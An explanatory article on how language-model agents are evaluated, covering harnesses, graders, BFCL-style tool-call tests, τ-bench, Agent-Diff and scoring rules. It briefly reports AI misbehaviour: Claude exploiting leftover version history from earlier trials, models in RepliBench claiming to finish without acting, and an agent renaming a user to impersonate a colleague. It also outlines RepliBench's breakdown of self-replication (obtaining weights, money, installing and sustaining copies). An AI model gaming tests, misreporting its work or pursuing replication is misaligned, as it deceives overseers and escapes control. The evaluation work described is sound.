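# Evaluating language-model agents: single-skill tests, multi-step scenarios and composite scores

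## What an agent evaluation consists of

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a program that reads and produces text, decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. For example, an agent can open an airline booking, work out the refund and send the money, while a chatbot without such software can explain the refund rules but cannot act on them. Companies use agents to write code, do research, operate desktop programs and deal with customers. An agent evaluation tests how well an agent works. Testers give the agent a job under controlled conditions and score the result, usually before real users depend on it.

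Neither the methods nor the vocabulary of agent evaluation has settled. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same layer of software. The most convenient set of definitions comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

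### Model, harness, tools and environment

In a hypothetical airline's refund agent, the model only reads and writes text and cannot access the airline's records itself. Software called the agent harness connects the two, passing the model its inputs and carrying out its requests. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six functions: turning raw feedback into something the model can use, choosing which instructions and history the model sees, managing retries and stopping, translating the model's proposals into operations, keeping a memory between steps, and enforcing permissions and budgets. To open a booking, the model writes a request. The harness checks that the request is allowed, runs it, adds the booking record to the text the model reads, and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the work ends or the harness stops it.

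The model's tools are the operations it may request. τ²-bench, a real benchmark (a published set of test tasks), includes an airline agent much like the invented one. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for that agent, including functions that fetch a reservation, check a flight's status, cancel a booking and transfer the customer to a human.

The environment is everything that the tools read or change. For the airline half of *τ-bench* (2024), researchers created 300 flights between 20 US cities and wrote a policy covering payment methods, baggage, changes and cancellations. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the cancellation rules, which let customers cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers can cancel business tickets, but they can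 cancel economy tickets only if they have travel insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check these rules, so an agent that misreads them can cancel a ticket it shouldn't, and the tester will find the mistake only by looking for it.

### Tasks, trials and graders

A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. Suppose a customer of the invented airline writes that it has cancelled her flight and asks for her $240 back. The agent succeeds if, at the end, the payment system holds exactly one refund of $240 to her card, the booking shows as cancelled, and she has received a message stating the correct amount. Each attempt at the task is a trial. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers normally run several trials. They may summarise the results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that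 all k succeed.

Testers use software called an evaluation harness to set up the environment, launch and record the trials, and add up the grades. It is separate from the agent harness, which is part of the system being tested. The evaluation harness must start every trial in a clean environment. On some internal tasks, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials.

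Each trial produces a transcript and an outcome, and both can be graded. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls, results and any written reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The two may not match. For example, an agent may end the conversation by telling a customer that her refund is on its way when the payment system contains no refund. A tester who grades only the closing message will pass that trial.

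A grader turns this material into a score, and it can be code, another language model or a person. A code grader might query the payment database for a refund of $240. Code graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A model grader scores the transcript against a written rubric, which suits questions such as whether the agent explained the decision clearly. Its scores vary between runs, and testers have to calibrate them against those of human graders, who are slow and expensive.

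One task can use several graders. Anthropic's sample refund task combines a rubric for empathy and clear explanation, a check that the refund went through, a check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a limit of ten turns. The tester may require a pass from every grader or set a threshold for their weighted total. A single task's score can therefore depend on how the tester weights the graders, before anyone combines results from different tests.

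Graders make mistakes, some of them large. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published scientific results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the benchmark was repaired and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, but because both changes were made together, one cannot tell how much each contributed. Graders also give credit that agents haven't earned. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited the scores from 9,218 runs and withdrew 143 positive ones that the evidence did not support, typically because outputs were empty or files were missing. Sometimes the success criteria are at fault. On one τ²-bench booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that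 gave the customer a better result, but it failed the task as written. Anthropic advises against taking any score at face value until someone has read some transcripts.

### Why a score belongs to the model and the harness together

An agent score measures a model running in a particular harness, though people usually quote it as a measure of the model alone. Changing the harness can change the score a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the same models in four harnesses, on the same tasks and with matched tool permissions and budgets. On ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that span several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.36 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness and 11.96 in Codex CLI. Every Codex CLI run ended normally with a result the grader could use, so crashes do not explain the low score.

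Changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models. On 45 software-repair tasks in the same study, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.11 to 30.56 in Codex CLI but lost to it by 32.22 to 62.78 in OpenCode.

The evidence for customer service is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 when only the harness setting changed. The difference is four tasks out of fifteen, with one trial each, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

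Harness effects are not always this big. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a test of two coding models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The harness mainly affected the amount of text processed per solved task, which differed by up to 40 times and largely determines cost.

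Hardy and colleagues measured how much this matters for rankings, using results from nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. Their reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Depending on the benchmark, it was between 0.935 and 0.994 for model-and-harness pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. The same results can therefore rank complete agents reliably but be weak evidence of which model is best in general.

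Evaluators handle this in different ways. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one fixed harness, on the grounds that a score from a commercial harness reflects that product's engineering and nobody can reproduce it once the product updates. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, lists each score by model and harness. In a mid-2026 copy of its leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in the Terminus 2 harness. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* also names both for a newer entry, listing GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI at 87.4%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts comparisons of models on long tasks only if the harness is public and the testers either hold it constant or vary it systematically. The invented airline has an easier problem, because it will deploy one complete agent and can test that agent.

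### One refund, tested in three layers

The $240 refund takes four steps. The agent must look up the booking, apply the fare rule, issue the refund and confirm it to the customer. A tester can examine this work in three layers.

The first layer tests each ability alone. For the lookup, the tester gives the agent the customer's message and checks whether it calls the right tool with the right booking number. For the fare rule, the tester supplies a correct booking record and the policy, and asks how much the airline owes. For the refund request, the tester supplies an approved amount and checks whether the agent produces a valid request. For the confirmation, the tester supplies a completed refund and checks whether the agent writes an accurate message. Every test starts from correct information, so a bad lookup cannot affect the fare decision, and the tester learns which abilities the agent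 has and where it is weak.

In layer two, the agent gets only the customer's message and does the whole job. This kind of test is called a scenario. It has several dependent steps, and the results of the agent's earlier actions carry over to later ones. If the agent opens the wrong booking, it may apply the fare rule correctly to that booking and still refund the wrong sum. It may also do every other step well but fail to send the confirmation. Layer two shows whether the agent can finish the job when everything around it works. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 283 benchmarks, makes the same distinction between these two layers. Tests of specific capabilities isolate abilities such as planning or tool use, which helps developers find weaknesses, while tests of integrated capability examine how agents coordinate those abilities over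 many steps.

In layer three, the tester runs the scenario again and introduces a fault, such as a timeout, an error message, a missing tool or missing information. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault by how likely it is to occur, how it alters the tool's response, and whether trying again can succeed. Retrying can work after a brief network timeout, but not when an account is suspended. The score for this layer is the recovery rate, the share of trials with a fault in which the agent still completes the task correctly. It shows how much the agent's success depends on nothing else going wrong. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), current benchmarks assume that tools respond correctly and on time. In its experiments, a harsh mix of mostly permanent faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

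A payment timeout is a particularly awkward fault. If an agent requests a $240 payment to a customer and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Xu (2026) points out in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that retrying risks doing the action twice, while assuming success may hide an action that never happened. The customer could end up with $480 or with nothing. A careful agent checks the payment records before retrying, and hands the case to a person if the records don't settle the matter.

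Much of that care can be built into the harness. Xu fed identical recorded model responses through several versions of the software around the model, then interrupted or replayed the actions. The actions were alerts and support tickets, but the difficulty is the same. In 200 such cases, the simpler versions repeated the action 117 times. Another version never repeated it. That version kept a durable record of each action and gave each request a fixed identifier so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat.

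### Agents A and B

Suppose the airline has two candidate agents, A and B, each with its own model and harness. The scores below are invented and given as percentages.

| Layer | What the score counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: single skills | Single-skill tests passed | 95 | 85 |
| Two: whole task | Fault-free trials with the correct outcome | 70 | 65 |
| Three: whole task with faults | Trials with a fault that still end in the correct outcome | 40 | 60 |

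A leads by 10 points on the separate skills and by 5 on the whole task, but B leads by 20 when faults are added. The scores do not show why, but B may have a more cautious model or a harness that checks the payment records automatically.

The rankings of real models also change with the type of task, though less dramatically. Liu and colleagues sort their text tasks into single-step, multi-step, and multi-step with tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the first two groups with 99.2 and 84.4, and GPT-6.1 Sol leads the tool group by 71.3 to 65.0. The comparison with A and B is only rough, because these groups draw on different source benchmarks and include no layer of deliberate faults.

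Which agent the airline should choose depends partly on how often its payment system times out, which the table doesn't show. It also depends on which scores deserve attention, and evaluators disagree about that. Some would test the parts, because a failed part shows an engineer what to repair. Others care only about whole tasks, because the customer wants a refund and a correct lookup alone doesn't provide one. A third group would concentrate on faults and repeated runs, because an agent that does well in a demonstration may fail under those conditions. Among those who want one number, some would combine the scores using a formula with published weights, while others would use a statistical model to estimate a common scale of ability from the results. Still others think that no single score should stand for an agent and that the airline should have to look at all three rows.

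## The case for testing one skill at a time

A failed single-skill test shows an engineer which step to repair. When an airline's agent fails to refund a customer, the fault could be in the booking lookup, the payment request or another step, and the missing refund alone doesn't show which.

Such tests are also quick and easy to repeat. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes 150 tool-use tests of a small model running on Apple chips. Each test needed a single response, which took 10 to 20 seconds and could be graded by ordinary code. Running all 150 in sequence takes 25 to 50 minutes, so a developer can repeat them after every change to the model or the harness. The tests use no live websites or payment services, so an outage cannot distort the comparison between two versions.

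### How BFCL grades a tool call

Those 150 tests come from a standard benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). The model receives a request and a list of functions (tools), each with a name, a description and the parameters it needs. It replies with a call, which names a function and gives a value, or argument, for each parameter. BFCL's single-turn tests end with that reply. Its newer tests cover long conversations, memory and web search, and a weighted formula combines all the results into an overall score. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running version 4, lists 5,106 tests, of which 3,641 are single-turn.

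A model can write the same function call in several ways, with different spacing or with the arguments in a different order. A grader that compared the text character by character would reject many correct answers. BFCL's grader therefore converts the text into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code by its parts and ignores its layout.

Llama Stack's *feat*, a software update that added the BFCL grader to Meta's toolkit for developers, shows the steps. The grader removes line breaks from the model's output, adds outer brackets if they are missing, and passes the text to a parser for Python, Java or JavaScript. If the text is not valid code, the call fails. Otherwise the parser extracts the function's name and stores each argument's value under the argument's name. A checker then compares these with the function's definition and a reference answer.

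According to *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), this comparison covers the function, its required and optional parameters, and their types, such as text or number. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that items in a list must appear in the right order. When a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole test.

Suppose the airline's refund function requires a booking number as text and an amount as a number. The test supplies an approved refund of $240 on booking K7M2QD, and the agent writes:

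`issue_refund(amount=240, booking_id="K7M2QD")`

The function name matches, both required arguments are there, each has the right type, and both values agree with the reference. The call passes, even if the reference lists the booking number first. Now suppose the agent writes this instead:

`issue_refund(booking_id="K7M2QD", amount="240 dollars")`

This is valid code that any human reader would understand, but it fails the test because the amount is text. A payment system that expects a number would probably reject it too. The engineer learns that the agent picked the right function and booking and needs help only with formatting the amount.

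Evaluators can partly choose how strict to be about types. *UniACE* (2026) has a language model apply BFCL's rules, with instructions that let it accept some numbers written as text, so an amount of "240" in quotation marks might pass. A checker written in code can also be too strict by accident. *Switchcraft* (2026) lists correct calls that BFCL's checker rejected because they contained nested structures, such as one list inside another, and also lists repairs to the checker.

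Using a model grader would not remove such errors. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites an audit in which BFCL's model-judged mode disagreed with human graders 20% of the time. The paper's own tests used a code grader to avoid this problem, but errors in the reference answers would affect that grader too.

### One call, several calls or none

BFCL sorts its single-turn tests by the response they require. In the simple category, the model gets one function and has to call it once. In the multiple category, it gets several functions and has to choose one. For example, the airline's agent can issue a refund, cancel a booking or change a seat, and the customer wants a refund. The parallel category requires two or more calls to the same function, for example to refund two passengers on separate bookings. The parallel multiple category requires calls to different functions, for example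 to refund one booking and change the seat on another.

Sometimes an agent should not call any function. In one example that EvalScope reproduces, a user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only available function calculates body mass index. BFCL has 1,124 of these "irrelevance" tests, nearly a third of its single-turn total. They matter a lot for the airline, because an agent that calls the refund function whenever a customer mentions money will pay out refunds that nobody approved.

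A high irrelevance score is a good sign only if the model also does well on the tests that require calls. The grader checks only whether the response contains a call, and Llama Stack's code counts a response that the parser cannot read as no call. A model therefore passes if it tries to issue a refund but garbles the request, or if it never calls anything.

### From a score to a repair

Testing one skill at a time can show precisely where a model fails. The small model on Apple's chips passed all 30 irrelevance tests, 19 of 30 simple tests, 13 of 30 multiple tests and 1 of 30 parallel tests. In the parallel categories, it almost always made one call when the request needed two, so a developer could start by fixing that.

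An average can hide this kind of information. In *Reasoning through Exploration*, OpenAI's o3 model averages 39.98 across four categories of expert-written tests, which suggests a mediocre model. But it scores 71.42 in the simple category, 88.50 in the multiple category and zero in both parallel categories. A zero over hundreds of tests may well mean that something in the setup allowed only one call at a time. If so, changing the settings would fix the problem, and retraining the model would be wasted effort.

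Testers can sort failures into even finer categories. *PluginEval* (2026) assigns each failed request one error type. The model may have missed a tool it needed, called one it shouldn't have, or supplied a bad argument. The benchmark divides bad arguments into wrong dates or times, missing values and incorrect values, and it counts judge failures separately.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how researchers used single-turn tests to find a fault in a small model, then traced it to the training data and fixed it. They had trained the model to take account of its tools' effects, and they compared it with the original on BFCL's single-turn tests. The trained model gained 157 correct answers and lost 272. Half of the losses were irrelevance tests on which it made a call when it should have declined, because in its training data a call had been the correct response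 whenever a request matched a tool's topic. The researchers then added examples in which a tool looked suitable but could not do the job. The irrelevance score rose from 75.0 to 89.6, level with the original model, but the new examples also made the model worse at asking for confirmation before it used unfamiliar tools.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a similar result from a similar remedy. The team added tool descriptions to training conversations that never used a tool, and the smaller model's irrelevance score was nearly double its predecessor's.

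Isolated tests also suit controlled experiments, in which only one thing changes. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, replaced JSON, the usual notation for describing tools to a model, with a more compact one called TOON. On BFCL's expert-written tests, the accuracy of one Mistral model fell from 89% to 53%. The requests and the grader stayed the same, so the notation is the obvious explanation. In their longer tasks, a badly formed call led to further rounds of reasoning and more calls, so it is harder to tell how much of the damage came from the notation itself.

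All of this evidence concerns the form of a call. Patil and colleagues inspected each call's structure without running the tools, which lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. As *Small agents should know what their tools do* points out, the grader therefore does not check whether the agent should have asked for confirmation or has already made the same call. For example, a correctly written request to send a customer $240 passes even if she received the money yesterday.

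This is less of a problem if testers use the single-call tests as a first check. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version for the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes only simple calls so that testers can find basic problems with tool use before they spend time on more complex tasks.

### Six abilities behind one tool call

A tool call is itself the product of several abilities. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *T-Eval*, an early attempt to separate them, tested six:

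| Ability | What the model must do | How the grader scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Propose the full sequence of calls | Pairs them with the reference plan by similarity, then measures the longest sequence in the right order |
| Reason | Write the next thought | Similarity to the reference thought |
| Retrieve | Choose the next tool | Comparison with the reference tool |
| Understand | Supply the arguments for the next call | Similarity to the reference arguments |
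| Instruct | Turn a given thought, tool and arguments into a request in a fixed format | Accuracy of the tool name and arguments |
| Review | Judge whether a tool's response achieved the goal and, if not, what went wrong | Multiple choice with five options |

To build the tests, the researchers had language models write requests for 15 tools and solve them step by step. Human reviewers kept 553 of 1,500 solutions, and the researchers split those into 23,305 test cases. For the later steps, the model being tested is given a correct record of the earlier ones, a design known as gold-history evaluation. An early mistake therefore cannot lower the score for a later ability. The tool responses are recorded, so an offline tool cannot lower that score either.

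The separate scores showed differences that were not visible in the totals. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar overall scores, 86.4 and 84.0, but on reviewing tool responses GPT-4 scored 94.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 75.6. The second comparison would matter much more to an airline whose payment system often returns errors.

The scores also showed that many open models of the time failed at formatting. On the instruct tests, LLaMA2-7B scored 68.7 when it could write its request as simple text but 0.2 when it had to use JSON. Formatting soon stopped being the obstacle for some small models. In *ToLeaP* (2025), which ran T-Eval on newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 99.12 on the JSON version of the same tests. It scored only 51.25 when it had to work out the arguments itself.

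Finer tests have a grading problem that BFCL largely avoids. A refund request has few correct forms, but a sensible plan or thought can differ a lot from the reference, so a model may lose marks for a good answer.

### Planning, execution and replanning on the web

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate websites, dividing their work into three layers. In high-level planning, the agent breaks the job into subgoals, such as "filter by price". In low-level execution, it carries out each subgoal by clicking, typing and opening pages. In replanning, which begins when a subgoal fails repeatedly, it either continues from the last success or writes a new plan. The study allowed one round of replanning.

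The researchers used 104 live-website tasks from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, in which experts had marked the essential intermediate steps. They turned these steps into human reference plans, then tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three small, inexpensive models from 2025.

To test planning, they compared the models' plans with the human ones. When GPT-5 nano planned in ordinary language, 60.6% of the human steps had a direct match in its plan, and 29.4% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. The researchers also had it plan in PDDL, a formal notation that specifies what must be true before each step and what the step changes. Direct matches rose to 67.7% and unmatched steps fell to 15.4%.

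To test execution, the researchers gave the agent the human plan, which removes the agent's own planning as a cause of failure. GPT-5 nano still completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. An end-to-end success rate could not have shown that these agents needed more than a better planner.

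The study also found that, during execution, 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that did not exist. The share of invalid actions was 34% when the agent had to describe both the action and its target, but 2% when it picked from a numbered list of possible actions, a change engineers can make without modifying the model.

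Replanning produced the most awkward result for single-skill testing. After one round of replanning, the agent completed more subgoals and tasks, but its plans resembled the human ones less. Direct matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL. The agent had explored the site by then and could apparently write plans that suited it better, yet its planning score fell. Resemblance to a human plan was therefore a poor guide to whether a plan would work.

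The exact success rates may be unreliable because GPT-5 nano judged whether each subgoal and task had succeeded, including in its own runs, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. Execution is also broad for a single skill, since it involves many dependent actions on a changing website. The study therefore locates the source of failure less precisely than BFCL, which isolates a single decision.

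### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Safety researchers also test components because they often want evidence that a system cannot do something, and a full test may be too difficult or dangerous to run. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, concerns autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that spread across the internet. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an event to everything it requires, and identified four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. It divided these into 20 families of tasks, which it ran in a closed environment with simulated services where possible.

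The argument depends on a simple piece of logic. If replication requires a certain component, an agent that cannot perform the component cannot replicate. In terms of probability, the agent's chance of completing the whole can be no higher than its chance of completing the weakest necessary part:

P(whole) ≤ the smallest P(component)

Likewise, if an agent cannot produce a valid refund request under any reasonable setup, and there is no other way to issue refunds, the airline can reject the agent before running any scenarios.

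The argument holds only if the component is necessary. All the models UK AISI tested failed to get past a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. The institute concluded that, without human help, they would face serious barriers in the traditional financial system. This is a weaker claim than saying they could not replicate, because an agent with a human accomplice, or with resources from elsewhere, might never face the check. UK AISI therefore limits its conclusion to "the model we are considering", meaning its own account of how replication would happen.

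Testers also have to see the agent's best performance, since a poor harness or too few attempts can make a capable model look incapable. UK AISI reported pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten trials succeeds. The best of the seven models it tested exceeded 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when given only the hardest variants. Pass@10 is a generous standard, because an agent that succeeds only 6.7% of the time would score 50% if trials are independent. An airline could not use an agent that unreliable, but testers trying to rule out a danger have good reason to count rare successes.

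Giving a model more attempts does not help if it avoids the task. Some models claimed to have finished without taking any action, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Some skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. All of these count as failures in the score, but none shows that the model lacked the ability, which is another reason to read the transcripts.

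A rule-out also becomes outdated as models improve. UK AISI expected progress in image generation to raise scores on the identity check substantially. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute's later Frontier AI Trends Report found fast increases in self-replication capabilities. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence about current models, and each new model needs its own test.

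UK AISI states that success on every component would not guarantee replication. The list of components may be incomplete, and each test begins from a state that the testers prepared. In the full task, the agent would have to begin each stage with whatever the previous one left behind, notice its own mistakes and keep going for much longer, and it can pass every separate test without doing any of these things.

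## The case for testing whole tasks

Supporters of whole-task tests count only the finished job, because a customer waiting for a $240 refund needs to receive the money. They also object to grading the steps along the way, because agents that make the right refund by different valid routes shouldn't lose marks. One agent may find the booking by its number and another by the customer's name, and they may check the flight's status before or after reading the fare rule.

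Anthropic advises against graders that require specific tool calls in a set order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. In *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of office-software tasks, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) add that an agent can make every expected call without producing the intended change.

### A simulated customer, a policy and a database

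τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, score a customer-service conversation mainly by its result. A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent follows a written policy and works on a database, which for the airline tasks includes 500 users and 2,000 reservations.

When the conversation between the two models ends, the grader compares the database with the state the task's author marked as correct, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires. The order in which the agent looks things up does not affect either check.

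τ²-bench adds three kinds of check, and each task uses whichever ones suit it. A status assertion tests one condition in the final state, such as whether a phone has service. A natural-language assertion tests a statement about the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. Action matching tests whether the transcript contains every call in the reference solution, which brings back some of the rigidity that outcome grading avoids.

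In the newer benchmark's telecom tasks, the simulated customer also controls a mock phone, and the agent has to talk them through the repair, perhaps by asking them to turn off airplane mode. When the researchers ran the tasks without a customer and gave the agent all the tools, success rates were about 20 percentage points higher, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer. A whole-task test can therefore help locate a weakness if testers vary one part of the setup at a time.

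Simulated customers make mistakes. In the original retail tasks, the simulator had an error rate of 40%, including a 12% rate of critical errors. In the telecom tasks, where the mock phone limits what the customer can do and report, the rates were 16% and 6%. An agent may therefore fail a task it handled well because the customer asked for the wrong thing.

### Checking what else changed

Suppose the agent refunds the $240 correctly but also cancels the customer's return flight. A grader that looks only for the refund will pass it. Pysklo and colleagues built their benchmark to catch this kind of damage. Their software copies every table in the database before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then lists the differences:

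- **Added:** records that exist only in the later copy.
- **Deleted:** records that exist only in the earlier copy.
- **Modified:** records with the same identifier but different contents.

The task's author states which differences should appear. For the refund, these would be one new payment of $240, one booking changed to cancelled, and one new message containing the amount. The author also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference, including a change to the return flight, fails the task.

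The researchers applied this method to 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state and missing unrelated changes. This criticism seems too broad, because some τ-bench tasks count as successful only if the agent leaves the environment unchanged.

Comparing database states can also miss skipped steps. If the agent refunds the right customer without first verifying her identity, the database may look the same as if it had verified her. An airline that requires the identity check has to look for it in the transcript. Skipping the check matters even when the refund is correct, because the next one could go to a thief.

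### Three ways to score the same refund

An agent may do only part of the job, or do all of it but cause damage elsewhere. Testers can score such a trial in several ways, and the choice greatly affects the result.

Suppose the airline awards one point for finding the booking, one for calculating the refund, two for issuing it and one for confirming it accurately. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 if the agent earns all five points and 0 otherwise.

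Partial credit rewards progress as well. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, divided 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm into checkpoints, each worth a number of points. Their formula gives half the score for progress and half for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

A blocking rule sets the score to zero if the agent does something forbidden. An airline, for example, might forbid its agent to alter any booking except the one under discussion. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes two benchmarks with such rules, and both count towards the company's weighted index. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in business software and gives credit for completed objectives, but none if the agent violates a guardrail. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks that require changes to open-source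 code, and work that fails any blocking check scores zero.

The table applies the three rules to four invented trials. The last column gives the share of points earned, or zero if the agent breaks the blocking rule.

| What the agent does | All-or-nothing | TheAgentCompany's formula | Points with a blocking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes all four steps | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes the refund but sends no confirmation | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
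| Works out the amount, then stops | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Completes all four steps and also cancels the return flight | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only for completing the task, so it doesn't show how close a failed agent came. An agent that paid the customer but forgot the message gets the same zero as one that never paid her. Anthropic uses a similar example to argue for partial credit, saying that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That is certainly true for an engineer, who has less left to repair, but the customer doesn't get her money in either case.

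An average partial-credit score doesn't show how often an agent finishes its tasks. Under TheAgentCompany's formula, an agent would average 0.40 if it completed 40% of its tasks and earned no points on the rest, or if it earned 80% of the points on every task but completed none.

Xu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the completion rate. Their best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit, which implies that it earned, on average, only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it did not finish. GPT-4o completed 8.6% and scored 16.7%, so nearly half of its score came from unfinished tasks. Current models are far stronger, but the same arithmetic would apply to them.

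Agent-Diff's results also show that partial credit can hide large differences in how many tasks models complete. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash had similar partial scores, 74.9 and 73.8, but Gemini completed 67% of the tasks and Grok only 52%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the score gives more weight to tasks with more requirements, but a company that needs finished work would prefer Gemini on these tasks.

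Of the three, only a blocking rule penalises the agent that cancelled the return flight. However, a score of zero could then mean either that the agent caused damage or that it made no progress. The rule also treats trivial and serious breaches alike, and it covers only the breaches that someone thought to forbid. One agent in TheAgentCompany could not find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Few testers would have written a rule against that. Agent-Diff is safer in this respect because any unexplained change, such as an altered user record, reduces the task's score to zero.

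The airline could reasonably use blocking rules for actions it cannot easily undo, and record each breach separately so that it is clear why a score is zero.

### How an agent can write well and fail

Some testers score the quality of the conversation instead. A model can grade any transcript against a rubric, even when no database holds a correct outcome. *ToolTurns*, a benchmark by Gholami, King and Flanigan (November 2026), measured how closely such scores agree with task success.

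Nine models received the same 2,620 problems. Each dialogue opens with a vague request, such as asking when a "big game" will take place, and a simulated user supplies the sport, team and month when the agent asks. Two follow-up requests build on the conversation. The tools' responses come from stored results or, where none exist, from a language model that imitates the tool.

A language-model judge then scored every dialogue on a weighted rubric and on task success, meaning whether the agent had fully met each request. In the rubric, correctness counted for 30% of the score, consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each, and adaptability for 10%.

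Claude Opus 4.8, which did best on task success, met 69.6% of the requests but met all three requests in only 39.8% of the dialogues. All nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request, a decline that a test of isolated requests could not show. Some of the decline may come from the grading, because the judge could not see tool results from earlier requests and sometimes marked correctly recalled facts as made up.

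The rubric ranked the models very differently than task success did. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.23 between the rubric and task success. It was 0.97 between the two measures of success, single requests and whole dialogues. A correlation across nine models is imprecise, but some of the reversals are large. GPT-5.4-mini came first on the rubric and eighth on task success, while GLM-5.2 came seventh on the rubric and second on task success.

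GPT-5.4-mini's behaviour explains much of the gap. It made 3.6 tool calls per dialogue, the fewest of any model, and answered 28.3% of opening requests without calling any of the task's tools. This helped it get the highest efficiency score, and efficiency contributed more to the differences between models than any other part of the rubric. An agent that does little also has few chances to contradict its tools, which helps its consistency score. In 63 dialogues, GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 on the rubric even though it failed all three requests.

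In one of these, the user wanted to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23. The phone database returned an alphabetical list of brands that stopped at Lenovo, so the agent could not find Samsung's entry. GPT-5.4-mini explained the problem accurately, asked whether to continue, retrieved the same list again and stopped without telling the user anything about the phone. It still scored 0.925 on the rubric, with full marks for correctness and relevance, because nothing it wrote was false or off the subject.

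Claude Opus 4.8 had the same problem, told the user that the database was unreliable, and described the phone from its own knowledge. It passed all three requests with a rubric score of 0.600. Whether this was the right response depends on what the user needed, and Gholami and colleagues decline to say which model behaved correctly. General knowledge may be good enough for a phone's features, but an airline would not want an agent to give a refund amount from memory when the booking system fails.

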